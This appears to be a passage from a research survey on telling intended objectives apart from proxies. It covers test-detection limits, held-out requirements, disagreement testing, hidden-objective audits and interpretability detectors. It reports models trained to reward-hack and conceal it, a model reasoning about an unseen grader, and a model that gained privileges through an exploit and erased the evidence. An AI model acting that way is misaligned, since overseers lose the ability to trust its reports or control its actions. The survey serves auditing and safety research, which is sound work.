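Testing bridges without guardrails would have exposed the second agent, but with a real model the tester may not know which sign matters. One alternative is to make tests harder to recognize. Santos-Grueiro proves a limit on how much behaviour can differ between tests and ordinary use, which depends on how well the model's input distinguishes the two. For example, if the best possible guess from that input is right only 55% of the time, no behaviour can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in use than in tests. If the guess is nearly always right, there is effectively no limit. Even the 10-point limit is too loose to rule out dangerous actions, since one that never happened in tests could still happen in up to about 10% of ordinary use.

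### Holding back some of the requirements

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose treating the designers' requirements as a sample from a larger population of requirements. Each requirement has its own source of inputs, its own loss between 0 and 1, and a limit on the average loss. For a self-driving car, one requirement might cover stop signs and another might cover collisions in hazardous situations. Engineers train the model on some requirements and test it on others from the same population. Because each requirement has its own limit, doing well on routine driving can't make up for failing the hazard requirement, however rare hazards are on real roads.

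Their first theorem gives the cost of measuring how much worse the model does on the whole population of requirements than on the ones it trained on. For each requirement, they take the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the acceptable level and square it, counting zero if the model meets the requirement. To estimate the difference between the two averages to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of being further off, it is enough to draw

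N = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε² fresh requirements, with k = 1/ε examples for each,

with both numbers rounded up. For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, ln(80) is about 4.382, so N is 3,506 and k is 10. The tester also makes 3,506 random draws from the training requirements, with 10 fresh examples each time. The total is 2 × 3,506 × 10 = 70,120 examples.

Ten examples give only a rough score for each requirement, but most of the errors average out over thousands of requirements. Each average still has a bias of at most 1/(4k), which is 0.025 for k = 10 examples. The random choice of requirements adds an error of at most 0.025, so each average is off by at most 0.05 and the difference between the two by at most 0.1.

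That is still a coarse measurement, because a model that missed every requirement by 0.3 would have an average squared violation of only 0.09. Lowering the error ε to 0.01 with the same method takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a more efficient method, for which the total number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε³, and prove that no method can improve on that rate in the worst case.

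A pass-or-fail test needs far fewer examples. With 60 fresh requirements and 35 examples for each (2,100 in all), a model that misses more than 10% of requirements by more than 0.1 has at most a 5% chance of passing everything. The engineers have to finalize the model before the test. If they change it in response to the results, they need new requirements.

These guarantees apply only to the population from which the requirements are drawn. If everyone who writes requirements for a cow detector pictures cows in pastures, a model that only detects grass may pass thousands of held-out requirements, because none of them includes a cow on a beach. Many near-duplicate requirements would make the test look thorough without covering anything new. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI system could generate requirements and look for missing ones, but warn that it might miss the same cases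 as the model under test. Held-out requirements are also tests, so a model that changes its behaviour when it detects signs of testing could pass them.

### Looking for disagreement

Testers first need a way to find inputs that distinguish one solution from another. Stress tests like those of D'Amour and colleagues start from a guess about what might go wrong. A tester without a good guess can run several models that perform equally well and look for inputs on which they disagree. If two models give conflicting answers to a factual question, the tester knows that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the right answer.

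Disagreements between models with similar accuracy are easy to find. In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) compared language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 multiple-choice questions. Pairs with similar accuracy disagreed on 16% to 66% of the questions. Among models that scored above 60%, the range was 16% to 38%.

Such differences can change the results of research. Yang and Wang had eight language models grade pupils' essays from a trial of a reading programme. All eight found that the programme helped, but the estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, compared with 0.44 from human graders. The model whose grades best matched the human grades did not give the estimate closest to 0.44. Yang and Wang use a simulated drug trial to show how this can happen. The drug's true effect on side effects is 1.0, and two simulated reviewers both label the records with about 94% accuracy.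 One mostly misses side effects in patients who took the drug, which gives an estimate of 0.37, while the other mostly misses them in the comparison group, which gives 1.43.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tried to make models disagree by having language models write requests that set two values against each other, such as following the user's instructions and giving sound business advice. They then rated how strongly the answers of 12 leading models favoured each value. Of more than 300,000 scenarios, over 70,000 produced strong disagreement across most of the models.

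Some of these scenarios also exposed problems in the designers' instructions. Zhang and colleagues checked five OpenAI models against the company's published specification for their behaviour. Three language models, one of which was also among the five tested, judged the answers. They flagged all five answers as breaking the specification or unclear in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, and in 5.1% of scenarios where the five models disagreed strongly. When five different answers all seem to break the rules, the rules may contradict each other. But any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time, so these rates are rough.

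Automatic searches often turn up differences that hardly matter. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) describes a search for the points in a text where two language models disagree most about the next word or part of a word, which found mainly low-level differences. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) looks for kinds of text that one model predicts better than another, and finds contexts as specific as the word "were" in "if you were". Such results help compare models but don't identify a model's objective. The regret-based training described earlier searches more directly for levels on which an agent pursues the wrong goal, but it needs a simulator and a correct reward.

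Agreement between models is much weaker evidence than disagreement. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) attributes this to the training data and default behaviour that models share. It reports that the first silently wrong translation came to light when a second model, which was being tried out to save money, disagreed with the original one. If both models had made the same mistake, the comparison would not have revealed it.

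Teney and colleagues address this by training several models at once on the same data and forcing them to differ, with a penalty on any two whose outputs are sensitive to the same small changes in the input. In the linear example, the intended solution responds only to x1 and the pure proxy only to x2, so this pair would receive no penalty. A second penalty keeps the models from differing only in their response to unnatural changes, such as changes to isolated pixels. If many different models can still fit the data, the task is badly underspecified, and the inputs on which their outputs differ are good candidates for further tests.

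Someone still has to decide which of the models is right, using expert knowledge or labelled examples from elsewhere. Even models deliberately made to differ can make the same mistake. In one of Teney and colleagues' examples, three models relied on different parts of a photograph, but all three wrongly answered that the man in it was wearing glasses.

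## Can examining a model's internals tell the solutions apart?

Behavioural tests can tell two solutions apart only if someone tries an input on which they behave differently. Examining the model's internals can sometimes tell them apart on an ordinary training input. In the linear model with two weights, the intended solution and the pure proxy both output 1 on the input (1, 2), but the intended solution gets all of that output from the first feature and the proxy gets it all from the second. Anyone who can see how much each feature contributes can tell which one the model uses, without having to find the input (1, 0), on which the outputs differ.

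Large networks also have intermediate results, called activations. A language model computes thousands of them at every layer for each token it reads, and a single one usually means little by itself. Researchers have worked out in detail how a few small networks compute their answers, such as the transformer that adds numbers as angles, and in those networks they saw the general method forming long before test accuracy rose. Doing this is much harder for a language model whose objective nobody knows.

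### Audits of models with a hidden objective

A fair test of these methods needs a model whose objective the organizers know and the investigators don't. For *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue reward hacking and to conceal this when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found it.

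Marks and colleagues also introduced a technique that doesn't need access to the internals. A chat model learns to hide its objective when it plays the assistant, so the investigator asks it to write the user's next message. These messages can reveal what its training data were about.

Three successes out of four are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't repeat the test once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator and tested it on 56 models. They trained each model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, combining two ways to teach it with two ways to train the model not to confess. The agent questioned a model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted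 as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Fixing the first words of the answer, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Pushing activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools all use a second language model to write varied prompts, and none examines activations. Five other tools do, including a sparse autoencoder, which splits an activation into a small number of features that people can often interpret. On the models that were easiest to audit, these five tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. The honesty tool did the most harm because it often made models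 admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

Agents sometimes failed to use the evidence they had. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by writing code that only worked for the given tests. The sparse autoencoder identified a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but agents kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code. In another case, the features pointed to AI regulation. The agent then asked the model about AI policy and found its bias against regulation in 8 of 16 runs, compared with 1 of 16 without the tool. With two of the tools that generate prompts, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs.

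These figures could be too low or too high. A more capable investigator might make better use of the activations. But Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activity, so an objective that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find. Even among these models, the hardest group had an average success rate of only 22.2% across all tools.

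In a 2025 audit by Taylor and colleagues, cited by Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box methods also failed to identify models that deliberately underperformed. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that its pre-deployment audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly, though such a model is easier to catch than one that hides its sabotage.

### Translating activations into words

Auditors now also use natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) explains that each autoencoder consists of two language models. The first writes a description of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the rebuilt activation close to the original, so a description that leaves out important information scores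 badly.

During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used this method to find cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the answer mentioned. This matters to an auditor because a model that aims to please a grader can earn the same score as one that aims to do the task. In another investigation, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview gained privileges through an exploit and removed the evidence. The descriptions characterized the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

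*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of whether the first model merely paraphrases the text around the activation. Researchers gave the same text to three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word without saying it. The first model's descriptions differed between the copies, so they must have depended on the activations.

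Descriptions can also help an engineer compare a model before and after fine-tuning. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that these descriptions can reveal what the fine-tuning was for before the model writes anything. They were better for detecting emergent misalignment than a method that uses only the model's answers, but worse than the best methods for comparing two models.

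The descriptions often contain false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these with a short final stage of training, in which another model rewarded true claims and penalized false ones. When they applied the same reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

A more basic problem is predicting what a model would do on a different input. Bazzani and Mossing gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 30 questions with the right option marked, followed by one with a wrong option marked. When it got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They tested whether the descriptions could reveal the mark's influence. Their improvements to the method helped on most other tests but not on this one. Karvonen and colleagues, whom they cite, tried to predict whether edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several methods that use activations, including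 the one Bazzani and Mossing improved, did no better than reading the transcript.

To tell two solutions apart, an auditor needs to use a model's activations on one input to predict its behaviour on another. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that those activations may carry little information about that behaviour. This is plausible for a model with a rare trigger, such as the simulated agent that took a risky shortcut only on bridges without guardrails. The rule for switching behaviour is in the weights, but it may not be detectable in the activations until the trigger appears.

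*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a judge model ranked the true account of a conversation above a false one in all 320 comparisons. But the false accounts came from other conversations, so the judge may have picked the true one just by recognizing the topic. An overseer has to choose between two accounts of the same conversation, such as one that describes an honest mistake and one that describes a deliberate lie.

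### A direction for emergent misalignment

Researchers can also look for one particular property, such as the broad misalignment that can follow narrow fine-tuning. An activation is a list of numbers, so one can treat it as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) takes 50 prompts, each with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and averages the activations over the tokens of each answer. The misalignment direction at a given layer is then

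v = (1/50) × sum over prompts of (misaligned average − aligned average).

The paper warns that v may also capture differences in content or style between the two sets of answers.

To test whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activations or subtract it while the model runs. Syed (2026), in *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four small models on insecure code. Syed calculated each direction as the difference in average activations between the fine-tuned model and the original, then counted how many answers to 115 questions unrelated to coding contained stray code:

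| Fine-tuned model | Answers with stray code | After subtracting the direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 70 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 55 | 17 |

In three of the models, subtracting a random direction of the same length changed almost nothing, so the effect depended on the particular direction. In Gemma, the result depended on which random direction Syed drew. Adding the direction to the original models had much less effect. Stray code rose from 4 answers to 14 in Qwen and didn't increase in the others. Stray code is a narrow measure, because a model can give harmful advice without writing any code.

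The directions don't transfer reliably. Syed used a linear map to carry each direction from one model to another. In 6 of the 12 pairings, the mapped direction reduced the number of answers with stray code by 13 to 46, but random directions worked about as well. The receiving models may have been sensitive to any disturbance of that size.

Even within one model, the direction depends on the training data. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar directions, with a cosine similarity mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). Li and colleagues found similarities close to this when both datasets consisted of advice or ordinary chat. But in the model Olmo, the directions for bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. In Qwen, just rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered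 the similarity to 0.46. When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the Olmo model trained on medical advice, the model became more misaligned.

### From a direction to a detector

A detector could measure how far an activation lies along the misalignment direction and flag those above some threshold. Syed reports that this method distinguished the fine-tuned model's activations from the original model's with 99.6% accuracy. But Syed tested it on the same 115 prompts used to calculate the direction, and it identifies which model produced an activation, not whether a particular answer is misaligned.

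A useful detector would have to avoid flagging models with harmless fine-tuning. Syed tested this by training Qwen on secure code, and the separation fell to 50%, the same as guessing. This is the right kind of control, although the reported effect size of exactly zero is surprising, because fine-tuning on almost any data shifts activations a little. The detector would also need to detect kinds of misalignment that its makers had no examples of, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that a single direction won't be enough for that.

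False alarms matter too if misaligned models are rare. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 is misaligned, and a detector flags it along with 0.4% of the others. The detector then raises about four false alarms for every misaligned model it catches. A flag is enough reason to examine a model more closely, but not enough on its own to reject it.

Detectors for specific misbehaviour are easier to build, because engineers can collect examples of it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes (simple formulas that turn an activation into a score) that detect it in real time. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be useful. Detecting cheating as it happens is also different from predicting it.

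### Many explanations of one network

The main objection to using internals is that explanations of a mechanism can be underdetermined, just as objectives are. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could test every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and running what was left. They found 85 different circuits that computed XOR perfectly.

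Méloux and colleagues then asked which logical operation each neuron performs. The answer can depend on the threshold above which an activation counts as 1. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one is 1, and 2 when both are. The neuron computes OR if the threshold is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5. They found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

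Starting from an algorithm didn't show which solution the network had learned. Researchers took two algorithms that build XOR from simpler operations and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if changing their activations affected the network's output exactly as changing the corresponding step would affect the algorithm's. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network.

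As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network to compute several logical operations at once reduced the number. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

Méloux and colleagues consider several replies. One is that an explanation needn't be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Another is to require more of an explanation, such as accounting for the parts of the model it leaves out. Nanda and colleagues' explanation of the adding network passes such a check, since the network still worked without the frequencies their explanation leaves out. Preferring the simplest circuit is less promising, because simplicity didn't single out one explanation in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

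The first reply is largely sufficient for an auditor. All 85 circuits give the right answer on all four possible inputs, so the choice between them makes no difference to what the intact network will do. An auditor can accept many explanations if they all predict the same behaviour on new inputs. In a language model, however, nobody can check every input, and two explanations that match all the activations studied so far may predict different behaviour elsewhere. The auditor then still needs an input on which the predictions differ, although comparing the two explanations may help to find one.

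Méloux and colleagues experimented only with very small networks and simple tasks, and they acknowledge that language models may differ. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scale has to show why.

### Reading the geometry of the loss

Some researchers hope to detect a change of mechanism without first working out the circuit. They use the local learning coefficient, λ, the measure of complexity from singular learning theory, which measures how the loss changes as the weights move. A computer can repeat this measurement for every part of a network and every stage of training, whereas people have to work out circuits one task at a time. But λ can't distinguish every pair of solutions. For example, it can't tell the intended solution from the proxy in the linear model.

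A related quantity, the susceptibility, measures how one part of a network responds to a slight change in the data distribution. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) measured it for the 16 attention heads of a language model with 3 million parameters, giving each token in its context a profile of 16 numbers. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports that susceptibilities in a model of this size linked repeated patterns in text to the circuit that continues them. The paper describes the approach as established in very small language models.

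Researchers have since applied these methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion. But in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) point out that nobody had an independently identified mechanism in such models to check the measurements against. They also found that the standard method moves each weight by several times its size, which changes the model's predictions. Earlier estimates at this scale may therefore describe a region well beyond the trained solution.

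Ji and colleagues made the comparison in Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on the task of closing nested brackets. They first identified a five-stage circuit by intervening on the model. Then they measured the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (attention heads and the blocks of neurons between them) at 154 points in training.

If the loss around a component is quadratic, their estimate of λ is

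½ × sum over directions of s·μ/(1 + s·μ),

where μ is the curvature in each direction and s is a number that the researcher chooses. Take three directions with curvatures of 1, 0.01 and 0.0001. With s = 100, they contribute 0.495, 0.25 and 0.005, for a total of 0.75. With s = 10,000, the total is 1.245. The estimate roughly counts the steep directions, at a half each, and s sets how steep a direction must be to count.

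When a component's average curvature changed during training, its causal effect on the brackets tended to change too, with a median correlation of 0.51. Most of this correlation came from a trend shared across the whole model. The count of steep directions was more informative about individual components, but it didn't track the growth of a circuit component that had already formed. So the geometry reflects the mechanism, but too loosely to replace interventions.

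None of these measurements compares an intended objective with a proxy in a large language model. Wang and Murfet came closest by using λ to steer training between two known algorithms, but their transformers learned only to classify brackets.

### What laboratories use now

Two leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain networks completely. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team announced its shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving safety problems directly. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of that team expressed doubts about sparse autoencoders and described a case where a simple difference between activations worked and more elaborate methods did not.

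Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Anthropic has to investigate what led its models to act in real incidents, such as cyberattacks by its models on outside systems.

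Anthropic already runs production monitors that build on translating activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood, and warns that some of the most useful ones could get worse as AI develops.

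For now, auditors can use evidence from a model's internals to choose their next behavioural test. For example, if activations suggest that the model is reasoning about a grader, an engineer can tell it that the grader prefers a worse answer and see whether the model's answer changes.
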